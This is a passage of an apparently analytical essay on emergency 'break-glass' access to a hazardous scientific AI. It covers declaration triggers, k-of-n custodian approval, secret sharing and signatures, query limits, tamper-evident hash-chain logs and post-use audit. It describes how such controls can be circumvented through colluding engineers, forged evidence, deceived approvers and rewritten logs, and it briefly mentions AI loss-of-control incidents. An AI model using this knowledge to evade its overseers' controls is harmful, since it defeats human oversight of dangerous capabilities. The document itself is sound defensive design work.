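Courts may not rule on whether an emergency declared by a government is real. The US Supreme Court had a prominent chance to do so in 2026 but decided the case on another ground.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the U.S. President restrict trade and other dealings with foreigners to meet an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, after declaring a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and over America's trade deficits, and imposed tariffs in response to each. Small businesses and 12 states sued. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six of the nine Supreme Court Justices held that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

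The Court considered what the President may do once an emergency exists, and did not rule on whether drugs or trade deficits were emergencies. The Act's list of nine things the President may do to imports and exports includes "regulate" and "prohibit" but does not mention tariffs or duties. The majority reasoned that Congress would have named such an important power if it had meant to grant it.

In the tariff case, the government claimed that nobody can review the President's declaration of an emergency. Chief Justice Roberts described this claim with evident unease and quoted Justice Jackson's 1952 remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", but he did not decide whether courts can review a declaration. Only two other Justices joined that part of his opinion, and *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the parts without a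 majority are not binding.

The Supreme Court therefore struck down the President's tariffs but left his emergency declarations in place. In his dissent, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, Justice Kavanaugh pointed out that nobody disputed the President's power to impose quotas or even total embargoes in a declared emergency.

The ruling also came more than a year after the President announced the first tariffs. Lower courts had already ruled against the tariffs but put their decisions on hold during the appeal, so importers kept paying. A government can refund a tariff, but if a court took a year to rule on an AI's emergency channel, it could not take back the answers the AI had already given.

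This is one decision about one American law, and courts elsewhere may be more willing to question a declaration. But it suggests that custodians should specify what access a declaration grants. A government could argue that almost any question qualifies under a rule granting "whatever access the response requires". If the rules instead list the permitted kinds of question and require the user to name the virus, a judge or reviewer can compare the list with the log without deciding how serious the outbreak was.

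### What AI emergency plans use as triggers

People who plan for AI emergencies have not agreed on a trigger that custodians could adopt. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which human oversight fails to contain an autonomous AI. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of these incidents and criteria for detecting them, and that developers write and practise escalation procedures.

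An AI that has escaped control needs to be contained, whereas an outbreak might justify wider access to an AI that is working properly. Custodians therefore could not use a threshold for loss of control to decide when to open the channel. They might use it to decide when to keep the channel shut, because an agency should not rely on an AI whose own behaviour is under investigation.

China has a more developed structure. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes an emergency law that divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

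Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to add capability thresholds to the prevention and monitoring phases. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to the precautions they would take if a model passes a given level. These thresholds tighten control based on what the AI can do, whereas a break-glass trigger has to loosen control based on what is happening in the world. A model that crosses a biological threshold is likely to be more useful in an outbreak as well as more dangerous, so its test results aren't enough to decide whether to allow emergency access.

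The four levels of severity are easier to adapt. A confirmed cluster of cases might open the forecasting tools, while evidence of spread between cities might allow the custodians to consider questions about vaccines. Grading the emergency this way would avoid a single declaration that opens everything.

Recent laws also set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Zhang and colleagues list 24 hours in California for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 72 hours for safety incidents in New York, and two days under the European Union's voluntary code for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines ensure that an authority hears about an incident, but they do not give anyone access to an AI in response.

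The British think tank Chatham House would have governments prepare crisis powers that activate automatically under conditions defined in advance, subject to scrutiny and limits set by the courts. Automatic activation would stop officials from delaying out of nervousness or exaggerating out of ambition. But it gives a good deal of power to whoever supplies the data. If two positive laboratory reports were enough to unlock the AI, an attacker could trigger emergency access by planting two false ones.

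### The triggers on Thursday evening

If the custodians in the invented outbreak required a WHO declaration, the health agency would not get access on Thursday night. If WHO acted as quickly as it did in May 2026, the agency might get access on Saturday. In the other three outbreaks in the table, WHO took longer than the ten working days that normal approval needs, so the agency would have got access sooner by applying the normal way.

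A reasonable-belief test would let the agency in within minutes. It would also grant access if the outbreak were fabricated or an impostor had passed the identity check. A vote by four of the seven custodians could take an hour or two and would give someone the chance to ask a second laboratory for its opinion.

The custodians could use different triggers for different requests. They could accept the agency's belief that there is an emergency for hospital bed forecasts, and require four votes and outside confirmation of the virus for hazardous questions. A WHO declaration would then be useful evidence, but the agency would not have to wait for one.

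The hardest case is a government that both declares the emergency and uses the AI. Many governments can declare a health emergency under their own law, and the agency that wants the AI answers to the same ministers who make the declaration. If the custodians grant access whenever a national government declares an emergency, the government can give itself access by declaring one.

Governments usually have reasons to play down an outbreak, since bad news can hurt trade and travel. If declaring an emergency also gave them access to a powerful AI, they would have a reason to exaggerate the outbreak, particularly if the defence ministry had its own questions for the AI. Officials might sincerely describe an uncertain cluster of cases as an emergency because the declaration has little downside for them and the AI might help.

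WHO's procedure avoids this, because the Director-General consults the affected countries but makes the decision himself. Custodians could similarly require confirmation from outside the country, for example from a foreign laboratory that has sequenced the virus. This would be unfair to some patients, because a country at war or on bad terms with its neighbours might find it hard to send samples abroad. In such a case, the custodians could vote to proceed without confirmation, but they should record why and give access to less of the AI.

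None of this would work against a government with legal power over the custodians. The American order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to suspend two models shows how quickly such a government can change who has access. The custodians might keep the formal right to refuse but be unable to use it, like the Romans who faced Sulla. In that case, they should at least make sure the reviewer is in another country and receives the log as the government uses the AI, so that the government cannot also decide who finds out.

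## How can the bypass be built so that some checks remain?

An emergency declaration lets the health agency skip the custodians' ten-day review, but other checks can remain. The agency's scientists can still prove who they are, a few custodians can vote, and the software can limit what the scientists ask and who reads the answers. These checks take minutes or hours instead of days, but any of them can fail during the emergency and lock out a legitimate agency.

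### Accounts for emergencies

The login is the first check on a request. The custodians would have to create the agency's account before any outbreak and decide what the account can do while nobody is using it. The computer industry's published advice conflicts on this point.

*The Data Enclave Advantage*, a white paper by a security vendor's staff, favours the dormant emergency accounts described earlier, which gain powers only after several people approve. It adds that the system should alert the security team at once and withdraw the powers after a very short, fixed period. The idea is sensible, but the white paper reports no test of it.

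Microsoft gives nearly the opposite advice to organisations that use Entra ID, its service for controlling who can sign in to what. It tells them to let emergency administrator accounts hold full powers permanently, because the activation step can fail. Suppose every administrator needs approval to activate their powers, and the organisation has not named any approvers. Entra ID then makes administrators whose powers are already active the default approvers. Since there are none, nobody can approve a request and the organisation is locked out.

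Microsoft's emergency account must work without the login system because it is used to repair that system when it breaks. The agency's account is for getting answers from an AI, so custodians could keep the two functions in separate accounts. The agency's account would have no rights until emergency access is invoked. The custodians' engineers would hold a repair account that always works but cannot query the AI. The repair account should be able to restore the last agreed list of approvers but not change it, or a thief could use the account to appoint new custodians.

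Much of Microsoft's other advice applies here with little change. An organisation should have at least two emergency accounts that use a different sign-in method from the everyday accounts, so that one fault does not disable both kinds. It should keep the physical security keys in fireproof safes in separate places. Microsoft also exempts emergency accounts from rules that could block a sign-in during a crisis, and protects them with a phishing-resistant sign-in method instead.

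Microsoft's usual arrangement is an account that belongs to no one person, so it remains usable if someone resigns or falls ill. Microsoft offers individual accounts as an alternative, which makes people more accountable. Custodians should choose individual accounts, perhaps for three named scientists at each agency, to avoid the trouble that shared passwords caused in Norway's hospitals.

An emergency user should have access to a form for submitting questions, but not to the machines that run the AI. Someone with direct access to those machines could copy the AI, which would make any later checks useless. Google follows a similar principle, called Zero Touch. It tries to remove its engineers' direct access to live systems and has them work through tools that make only predictable, controlled changes.

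### How many custodians must agree

The bypass can require approval after login. Google requires a justification and a second person's agreement for some access to its live systems, a control it calls multi-party authorisation. The custodians of a scientific AI could require more people to agree by using k-of-n approval, in which any k of n designated approvers must consent.

Some designs grant emergency access without anyone approving it at the time. In *Patient-centric health data sovereignty* (2023), a government body can open any patient's file in an emergency because the system creates permission for that body to read each record when the patient uploads it. This is fast and has few parts that can break, but one dishonest official or stolen login could expose every file.

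Requiring more approvers protects against dishonesty but makes it harder to find enough people at night. Suppose the custodians can each be reached within an hour with a probability of 0.7, and are each corrupt with a probability of 0.05. If the seven are independent of one another, the figures are as follows:

| Approvals required | Chance that enough custodians are reachable | Chance that enough are corrupt to open the AI alone |
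|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | over 99.9% | 30% |
| 3 of 7 | 97% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 7 | 87% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 65% | 0.0006% |
| 7 of 7 | 8% | under 1 in a billion |

The earlier calculation that made four votes look like a good compromise assumed that all seven custodians were awake and reading the request. If each can be reached only 70% of the time, and still recognises 80% of the emergencies that are real, requiring four votes opens the AI within an hour in 63% of real emergencies, instead of 97%.

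Lowering the requirement from four votes to three would raise the share of real emergencies in which custodians can open the AI to 86%. A paid rota would be a better remedy. If it made each custodian reachable 95% of the time, they could open the AI in 94% of real emergencies with the four-vote rule still in place, and a corrupt group would still need four members.

These figures assume that each custodian's availability is independent of the others', but a crisis tends to make several unavailable at once. If one emergency in ten also cut off the network that all seven custodians use, they could open the AI in at most 90% of emergencies, whatever the voting rule. Microsoft advises checking that a shared sign-in device can connect through two routes that don't fail together, such as a building's wireless network and a mobile phone network. Custodians should be spread out for the same reason.

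Corruption is also correlated across custodians. Custodians with the same employer can come under the same pressure, and a government can compel everyone who lives in its territory. If four of the seven live in one country, its government might be able to open the AI by itself, and the 0.02% in the table would not apply. The custodians could prevent this by having no more than three of them live in any one country.

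### Splitting a key, or signing a request

Custodians can enforce a *k*-of-*n* rule mathematically with secret sharing, which splits a digital key into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them can rebuild it.

If the key is the number 5 and the rule requires two people, an engineer can draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as *y* = 5 + 3*x*, and give each custodian a different point on it, such as (1, 8), (2, 11) or (3, 14). Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses at 5. One custodian alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. A rule that requires three people uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and a rule that requires four uses a cubic curve. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which too few points reveal nothing about the key.

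This is much better than splitting a password into pieces. An earlier version of Microsoft's guidance described organisations that split an emergency password across two or three pieces of paper and keep them in separate safes. If a fire destroys one safe, nobody can use the account. A thief who finds half of a 16-character password has only eight characters left to guess.

With secret sharing, however, the whole key exists in one place once the custodians combine their pieces, and whoever holds it can keep a copy. The custodians can also combine their pieces in secret. Chiang, David and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs*, warn that people who share a decryption key can run a joint computation to decrypt whatever they like undetected. The paper proposes a form of encryption meant to expose such groups.

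For an AI that runs on the custodians' own servers, signatures would probably work better than a split key. Each custodian digitally signs the agency's particular request. Once the server has four valid signatures, it opens the AI for that request only. The custodians never assemble a key that they could reuse, and the server can store the signatures in a log that shows any tampering.

Anyone who can change the server's software can then get around the signing rule. If four custodians must sign but two engineers can rewrite the software that counts the signatures, a plot needs only two people. *SoK* (Blessing, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) describes StartMail, an encrypted e-mail service that lets a user recover a lost key with the help of two staff members' keys, and points out that two colluding employees could recover the key without the user.

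The custodians should therefore apply a similar rule to the engineers. Google checks code before it runs on its live systems, and Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains that this limits what any employee can do alone. The limit applies whether the employee is malicious, has lost control of an account, or received too much access by mistake.

### Honest approvers who are deceived

Extra approvals do little against bad evidence, and honest approvers can be easy to fool. Facebook used to let locked-out users regain access with codes from three of five friends they had chosen. Blessing and colleagues describe a scam that spread in 2017, in which attackers who had taken over an account posed as its owner and asked the owner's friends for help with a recovery code. The link they sent was for resetting the friend's own password, so a friend who returned the code lost their account too.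 Facebook later dropped the feature without giving a reason.

Blessing and colleagues also warn that software can now imitate a person's voice well enough to fool close contacts. Recognising the health minister's voice on the telephone is therefore weak evidence of who is calling, and the custodian should still call back.

Custodians can make deception harder by dividing the checks among themselves. One could call the agency, another could contact a second laboratory, a third could find out whether hospitals are admitting patients, and a fourth could study the questions. A forger would then have to fake four kinds of evidence. Divided checks take longer to organise, so the custodians should assign them before an emergency.

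### Limits on what the agency can ask

Emergency approval doesn't have to unlock the whole AI. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* shows how software can use evidence of the emergency to determine the limits of access.

Suppose a patient arrives unconscious and the medical sensors show very little oxygen in the blood. The software compares the readings with fixed criteria and identifies hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. It then looks up the labels relevant to hypoxia in a prewritten table. A trusted outside authority checks the request and signs a token naming the doctor, the patient and the permitted labels. The record system releases only episodes of care that carry a permitted label.

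This procedure is claimed to have four properties: the same readings always produce the same limits, the system releases nothing without a permitted label, the patient's own restrictions cannot narrow what the doctor sees, and every release can be traced to a token. These follow almost directly from the procedure's definition, so they hold if the sensors, labels and software are all sound. The framework relies on a trusted central system to enforce the rules and does not use encryption to ensure that the system follows them.

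Its designers also ran a simulation with invented patient records and six kinds of emergency. In records with 500 items, the procedure released between 7% of the items (for low blood sugar) and 22% (for physical trauma). In records with 1,000 items, it released between 4.5% and about 15%. The limits can therefore be narrow, but the simulation did not test whether a doctor would have needed any of the withheld items, so it does not show that the procedure releases the right ones.

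The rule is also looser than it first appears. If *T* is the set of labels on an episode and *L* is the set of permitted labels, the system releases the episode whenever

*T* ∩ *L* ≠ ∅

which means that they have at least one label in common. An episode labelled both "trauma" and "psychiatry" would come out whole in a trauma emergency. For a scientific AI this would be dangerous, since an answer about vaccine design might also explain how to make the virus spread faster. Custodians should use the stricter rule

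*T* ⊆ *L*

which releases an answer only if every one of its labels is permitted.

Labels are harder to apply to an AI's answers than to hospital records. Someone can label a record before an emergency, but the AI's answer doesn't exist until someone asks the question, so a person or another program must label it under pressure. A harmless question can also get a hazardous answer, so the custodians would have to check both.

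The custodians could also adjust the guardrail described earlier, which withholds answers that raise the odds of harm too far. They could set its threshold at 0.5 in ordinary times and let four votes raise it to 1 in an emergency. The agency could then see the answer in the earlier example, which scored about 0.7. An answer that raised the chance of a mass-casualty event from 1% to 5% would score about 1.7 and stay blocked. Responders in Hugging Face's position could get help without anyone being able to turn the filter off.

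### How many answers, and who reads them

The risk of misuse depends on the number of answers as well as their content. Suppose each hazardous answer has a 0.1% chance of leading to misuse. The chance is then about 1% for ten answers and 18% for 200. On the invented harm figures used earlier, a channel stops being worthwhile once the chance of misuse reaches 1%, even if every emergency is real. If ten hazardous answers would help an agency as much as 200, it should therefore get ten, and the custodians should vote again before it gets more.

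A limit on the number of queries also makes it harder to break a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. An AI that keeps no memory of earlier queries judges each part by itself, so it may miss the pattern. A person reading ten queries in a row is more likely to notice it than one reading 200.

The agency should also get the least hazardous answer that would be useful. For example, if it has 12 candidate vaccines and can test three this week, the AI could name the three most likely to work without explaining which features of the virus make them work. If the agency needs more than the names, it can say why and ask again. This will sometimes waste a few hours. Scientists will also reasonably distrust a ranking they cannot examine, so the custodians should expect some second requests to be justified.

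Somebody also has to decide who reads the answers. *The Data Enclave Advantage* describes a "data enclave", an isolated computing environment that holds only the data someone has permission to use. It collects the data from the company's systems, then disconnects from them before letting the user in. A written "data contract" sets out who may see the data, for how long and for what purpose. The custodians could put hazardous outputs in a similar environment, where three named virologists could read them but not download them. The virologists could still photograph the screen or remember what they read, but they could not accidentally forward a file to colleagues.

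For the most hazardous outputs, the custodians could add a second reader, an outside virologist who sees the answer before the agency does and can withhold or shorten it. If this review takes an hour and the delay loses 10 of the 1,000 units of benefit, the reader is worth adding as long as the chance of misuse falls by more than 0.01 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but the calculation has to include the risk that the reader leaks the answer. The custodians should vet second readers as carefully as they vet each other.

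Finally, the software can attach duties to an override. The model in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) and a 2011 model called Rumpole both let the access policy include such duties. An agency might have to name the virus before it gets an answer and report within a day on how it used the answer. The software can enforce the first duty by withholding the answer, but for the second it can only send reminders and report a failure to comply. The custodians should therefore demand as much as they reasonably can before the software answers.

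### Encryption that reveals an opening

All these limits rely on the people who run the system. Cryptographers have tried to build emergency access that does not rely on them, or that at least nobody can use in secret.

The obvious alternative, leaving a spare key with someone trustworthy, makes secret misuse possible. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, which concerns police access to encrypted data, explains that someone can misuse a stored decryption key without leaving a detectable trace.

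*Break-glass Encryption* (Scafuro, 2019) describes a scheme for a person who keeps encrypted files with a cloud storage company and then loses the key. The company can help open a file once. If it opens one without permission, the owner finds out the next time they read any of the files and can prove it to others.

The owner gives the company a small tamper-resistant device that contains the key. Later, somebody claims to be the owner and to have lost everything. The company cannot ask for a password, so it sends an alert to an address that the owner registered in advance and waits for a set time. An owner who still has the key can use it to refuse. If nobody refuses, the company treats the silence as permission. The device decrypts one file, encrypts the contents with a new key chosen by the person asking, and produces a replacement copy of the file marked as opened.

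A dishonest company could throw away the marked copy and keep the old one. Scafuro therefore requires the device to renew every file at regular intervals, stamping it with the current time and, if the file has been opened, the time it was first opened. An owner who downloads a file with an old stamp knows that the company has cheated.

Scafuro called the scheme "admittedly impractical" and offered it to show that such encryption is possible. The scheme deters only companies with a reputation to lose, because it reveals a wrongful opening after the contents have been exposed.

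*How to Recover a Cryptographic Secret From the Cloud* (Orsini, Scafuro and Verber, 2023) presents a scheme meant to prevent wrongful openings as well. Requests go on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can quietly alter, and the owner has a set period, such as a week, to reject a false one. A protected area of the company's computer releases the secret only if that period passes without a rejection. The paper proves the scheme secure in a standard mathematical framework, assuming nothing leaks from the protected area, but acknowledges that attacks on such hardware exist. The owner must also keep watching for requests, or pay someone else to do so.

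Blessing and colleagues doubted that any scheme of this kind would ever suit the general public. People often fail to react to warnings about their accounts. Someone who has died or is in a coma cannot reject an access request, so any relative who knows the account name could get in by requesting access and waiting.

This criticism applies less to the AI's custodians, who can pay staff to watch for requests at all hours. But treating silence as permission would still be a poor rule for them, because an attacker who cut off all seven custodians would only have to wait for access, and a crisis might cut them off even without an attacker. If the custodians use such a rule at all, it should give access only to forecasts and other harmless tools.

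Orsini and colleagues also cancel the process when two people claim the same secret at once. This keeps the secret safe, and an owner who is locked out can usually bear the delay. In an outbreak, though, the same rule would let an attacker block the real agency by filing a false claim each time the agency filed its own.

This kind of encryption also protects files that already exist, but the AI has yet to write most of what the agency wants. The custodians could encrypt the AI itself, but decrypting it once would release everything it can do. The more useful idea to borrow is the device that cannot decrypt a file without marking it. Custodians could similarly build the AI's servers so that the hardware releases an answer only after recording the question somewhere the operators cannot reach. Nobody could then use the emergency channel in secret, though a hazardous answer would already be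 out by the time anyone read the record.

### Drills

Checks that people rarely use tend to stop working without anyone noticing. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that if an organisation doesn't test its accounts, it may discover during a crisis that the credentials have expired. Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days, and another whenever the relevant staff change.

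More frequent tests make the emergency login more likely to work when it is needed. Suppose the agency's login breaks at random about once every two years, and nobody notices until the next test. It will be broken about 6% of the time if the agency tests it every 90 days, and about 21% of the time if the agency tests it once a year.

In a drill under Microsoft's guidance, staff sign in and confirm that the account works for its intended tasks, that using it sets off the alarms, that the list of authorised people is current, and that those people know the procedure. They also change the safe combinations regularly. In a drill for the AI, someone at the health agency should sign in from where they would work in an emergency, get the custodians' signatures, and ask a harmless question.

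Drills would also replace some of the invented numbers with measured ones. If the custodians' office called all seven members once a month at an unannounced hour, it would have 84 results after a year. If those results are independent, they are enough to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often a custodian can be reached. If several custodians keep missing the same rounds of calls, the results are not independent.

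The office should also sometimes send a false request, with a forged laboratory report and a phone call from an anxious official, and count how many custodians approve it. This is the only practical way to find out whether requiring four votes protects as well as it seems to. The custodians could not be told in advance, and a designated person would have to stop the request before it opened access to the AI.

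Drills also give attackers an opportunity. Microsoft advises telling the security staff that a test is under way, so for an hour or so they expect alarms and may ignore a real one. The custodians can reduce this risk by setting the test question in advance and having the server refuse everything else until the drill is over.

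## How can emergency use be audited afterwards?

Voting rules and limits on questions reduce what can go wrong during an emergency, but a post-use review is still needed to find out what the agency did.

Suppose the health agency in the invented outbreak used the AI from Thursday evening until the following Tuesday and asked 200 questions. The reviewer would need to establish whether the trigger had been met, whether each question served the outbreak response, who saw the answers, and where they went. The reviewer should be able to determine whether the trigger was met from the custodians' files, which contain the request, the laboratory reports and the votes. To judge the questions, the reviewer needs the full text of each question and answer, and the decision the answer was meant to inform.

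It is much harder to trace where the answers went, even for organisations that handle secrets every day. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees covert surveillance by British public bodies. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes a review of USB sticks, tablets and laptops at two intelligence agencies, MI5 and GCHQ. Both agencies were unable to locate a considerable number of devices that might have held classified material, some of it top secret. Most of the missing devices were encrypted or needed a PIN, but the agencies had kept inadequate records of who took them and whether they were returned.

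The AI's answers are harder to trace once an agency shares them with contractors. Britain's housing ministry hired outside firms to gather information about unsafe buildings, and the firms used intermediaries who questioned people under a false cover story. The ministry had received only a summary, so IPCO's investigators had to go to the firms to learn what they had done. A health agency that passes answers to a private laboratory could know just as little about what the laboratory did with them. The custodians should therefore grant access only if the reviewer can question the agency's partners and inspect their records.

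### Judges who review urgent surveillance

Surveillance law is a good model for post-use review because it lets officials act without a judge in an emergency and has a judge review the decision afterwards. In Britain, a warrant to hack into someone's equipment normally needs the approval of a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the person issuing the warrant skip this approval if they consider the need urgent. They must then inform a commissioner, who has until the end of the third working day after the day of issue to approve or refuse the warrant. For example, a warrant issued on a Thursday evening would need a decision by the end of Tuesday. The Act has the same procedure for urgent interception of communications.

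The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows a longer delay. The Attorney General can authorise surveillance in an emergency, but the government must apply to a special court within seven days, and surveillance must stop by then if the court hasn't approved it. The text on govinfo, the government's official publishing site, sets the same deadline for emergency physical searches. The 1978 Act allowed only 24 hours of emergency surveillance.

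The newest report listed on IPCO's *Annual Reports* page in August 2026 covered 2024. That year's figures for the two British powers were as follows:

| Power | Warrants approved | Of which urgent | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,058 | 264 (9%) | 1 |
| Targeted hacking of equipment | 3,028 | 565 (19%) | 8 |

Commissioners refused 13 applications across all the powers they review. IPCO's table of refusals does not list urgent warrants separately, but even if all nine refusals above were of urgent warrants, commissioners would have refused only about 1% of urgent warrants.

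Such a low rate could mean that officials claim urgency only when they have good reason to, or that commissioners are reluctant to condemn what has already happened. The rate also leaves out applications that improved after commissioners asked for clarification, which they did in 93 cases. In most of these, the applicant supplied enough information or revised the application. In an urgent case, officials have already acted, so revising the application cannot change what they did.

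Custodians should count partial refusals as well as full ones, as the American figures show. The surveillance court received 352 applications in 2024 and denied none in full, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, but it modified 72 orders and denied 15 in part, together about a quarter of the total. The office's summary doesn't separate emergencies, but the statute, also on govinfo, requires official reports to count emergency surveillance and how often the court later approved or denied it. Custodians should publish the same figures for uses of their emergency channel.

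After a refusal, the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires officials to stop the hacking as soon as they reasonably can. The commissioner may order them to destroy the material or set conditions on how they keep and use it. The officials can argue their case and ask the chief commissioner to reconsider these orders. Anything they did before the refusal remains lawful. In America, the government may not use material from unapproved emergency surveillance as evidence or disclose it in court, even if the surveillance ended before the seven days were up.

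Neither remedy would work as well for a hazardous output, because its readers would still remember it. Deleting copies would still reduce the chance of a later leak, so a reviewer should be able to order it. The custodians could also bar an agency from publishing or patenting results obtained through an unjustified invocation. That would remove much of the benefit for a researcher who only wanted to skip the queue.

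Three working days would also be too long to wait, because the agency would have asked all 200 questions by the Tuesday deadline. A reviewer who started on Friday morning could stop an improper invocation after the first night.

Reviewers can also notice when people start claiming urgency too often. British police and other bodies that want phone or internet records grade their own applications by urgency, and Priority 2 entitles them to a decision within six working hours. The share graded Priority 2 more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25%. Routine applications took longer as a result, and inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the grade. After the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office took this up with them, the share fell to 18% by November. Applicants still needed approval before they got any records, so this was not break-glass access, but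 it suggests that a central reviewer can at least partly reverse the overuse of urgent claims.

### A log that reveals tampering

A custodian who opened the AI improperly would have a reason to alter the log before the reviewer read it. Engineers can make such changes detectable with a hash chain. A hash is a short value computed from data, and changing the data almost always changes the hash. In a chain, each log entry's hash is computed from both the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash.

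A toy version is simple enough to do by hand. Give each kind of log entry a code number. To get an entry's hash, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the entry's code, and keep the last two digits. If the chain starts from 50 and the first entry has the code 12, the sum is 7 × 50 + 12 = 362, so the hash is 62. Now suppose a custodian disguises a hazardous question as a second bed forecast by changing its code from 45 to 12:

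| Log entry | Original code | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency asks for a bed forecast | 12 | 62 | 62 |
| Agency asks a hazardous question | 45 | 79 | 46 |
| Agency logs out | 30 | 83 | 52 |

The custodian changed only the second entry, but the last hash changed too. Anyone who had written down the original last hash, 83, would know that somebody had altered the log.

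The toy rule is easy to cheat because many codes lead to the same two digits. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash. But even with a perfect hash function, a custodian who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. The altered log would end in 52 and be internally consistent. Only a person who had kept the original final hash, 83, could expose the change, so someone outside the custodians' control must hold a copy of that hash.

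The server should send each hash to the outside holder, and get a receipt, before it releases an answer. If it sent its latest hash only once a day, a custodian could rewrite anything recorded since the last transmission. Requiring a receipt adds a way for the channel to fail, so the custodians should have two outside holders in different countries and accept a receipt from either.

The holders can detect tampering without reading the questions if they store a hash of each log entry. The server must mix a secret random number into each entry before hashing it, so that a holder cannot find out what the agency asked by testing guesses. Nobody can rebuild a deleted entry from its hash, so the holders should also store an encrypted copy of the full log that only the reviewers can decrypt.

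*Blockchain-enabled EHR access auditing* (Ullah, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate design. It uses a blockchain, with copies on many computers, to record who opened a health record, when, and for what purpose. It also logs failed attempts, and a program on the blockchain checks that the policy allows the stated purpose. For a small group of custodians, two outside holders would do much the same job more simply. The purpose check has a more basic limit, because software can confirm that "vaccine research" is a permitted purpose but can't confirm that the user is doing vaccine research.

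A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, or a statement that was false when somebody entered it. Sir John Goldring investigated how Britain's High Court and a surveillance tribunal came to receive false evidence in the case of Agent X, an MI5 informant. He found "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). A reviewer of the AI should therefore check the agency's account against the server's log and the second laboratory's results.

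### Can software do the reviewing?

Large hospitals log far more accesses than anyone could read, so researchers have tried to automate the review. In 2011 Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre described explanation-based auditing, in which software searches the hospital's other data for a reason for each access. For example, a patient's appointment with a doctor explains why that doctor opened the patient's record. People then need to examine only the accesses the software cannot explain.

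In *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*, Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle propose a system for electronic health records in which users have to justify their access when an auditor asks. In their example, Dr David reads the record of a patient, Alice, and the hospital's privacy officer later asks why. David can submit a proof based on a log entry showing that Alice had become his patient and the hospital's rule that doctors may read their patients' records. Software then checks that the permission follows logically from the two. If he had relied on someone else's permission, the auditor would ask that person to justify giving it. Finding a proof can be difficult, but checking one is easy, and the checking program is short enough for a person to inspect by hand.

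Both methods work best when most accesses have an ordinary reason. An unconscious patient brought in from a car crash has no appointment, so the software would probably flag the kind of access that break-glass is meant to allow. With the AI, the software could instead miss misuse, because the declared outbreak would seem to explain every question the agency asked. The custodians could make the test stricter by requiring the agency to record a task for each question, such as choosing between candidate vaccines. Software could then flag questions that matched no task, but somebody planning misuse could still record a plausible task first.

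Anomaly detection looks for unusual behaviour rather than accesses that lack a recorded reason. In *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026) trained a program to compress and then reconstruct descriptions of normal accesses. The program reconstructs unfamiliar patterns poorly, so a large error serves as a warning. It achieved an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1, which combines precision (the share of flagged accesses that are improper) and recall (the share of improper accesses that the program flags).

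*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports a best precision of 0.655 and a best recall of 0.977 in its tests, achieved by different algorithms. Another set-up, which classified accesses as malicious or non-malicious, reached a precision of 0.998. The results evidently depend a good deal on the test set-up.

Both teams tested their programs on synthetic logs, and Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that tests on real audit logs are rare. When researchers invent a log, they decide what misuse looks like, but a real insider may deliberately behave like everyone else. The researchers also decide how common misuse is, which greatly affects the score.

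Suppose that 50 of a hospital's 10,000 accesses are improper, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 45 improper accesses and 199 proper ones, so only 18% of its flags are correct. Although the detector makes few mistakes of either kind, most of its flags are false alarms because proper accesses far outnumber improper ones.

The detector's F1 score on this log would be about 0.31. On a log in which half the accesses were improper, 98% of its flags would be right and its score would be about 0.94. A high score on synthetic data is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a hospital would get, unless misuse is as rare in that data as it is in real life.

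Even with so many false alarms, this detector would help the hospital considerably. Staff could review 244 accesses instead of 10,000, and about one in five would be improper. They would miss five improper accesses, which a hospital may have to tolerate.

The custodians of an AI should instead have people read the whole log of every invocation, as long as invocations remain rare. Relying on the detector would save a virologist most of the 33 hours needed to read the agency's 200 questions, but it would leave a 10% chance of missing any given misuse, which amounts to 100,000 units of harm on the invented figures used earlier. The detector would probably also perform worse than in a hospital, because the custodians would have no large record of normal emergencies to train it on.

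Software could help by listing the most unusual questions first. The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024, is exploring AI tools for its own work but says it will not outsource its decisions to them. Human readers make mistakes, so the custodians should have two people read the same questions. If each catches 80% of improper questions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 96%.

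### Judging a scientific question

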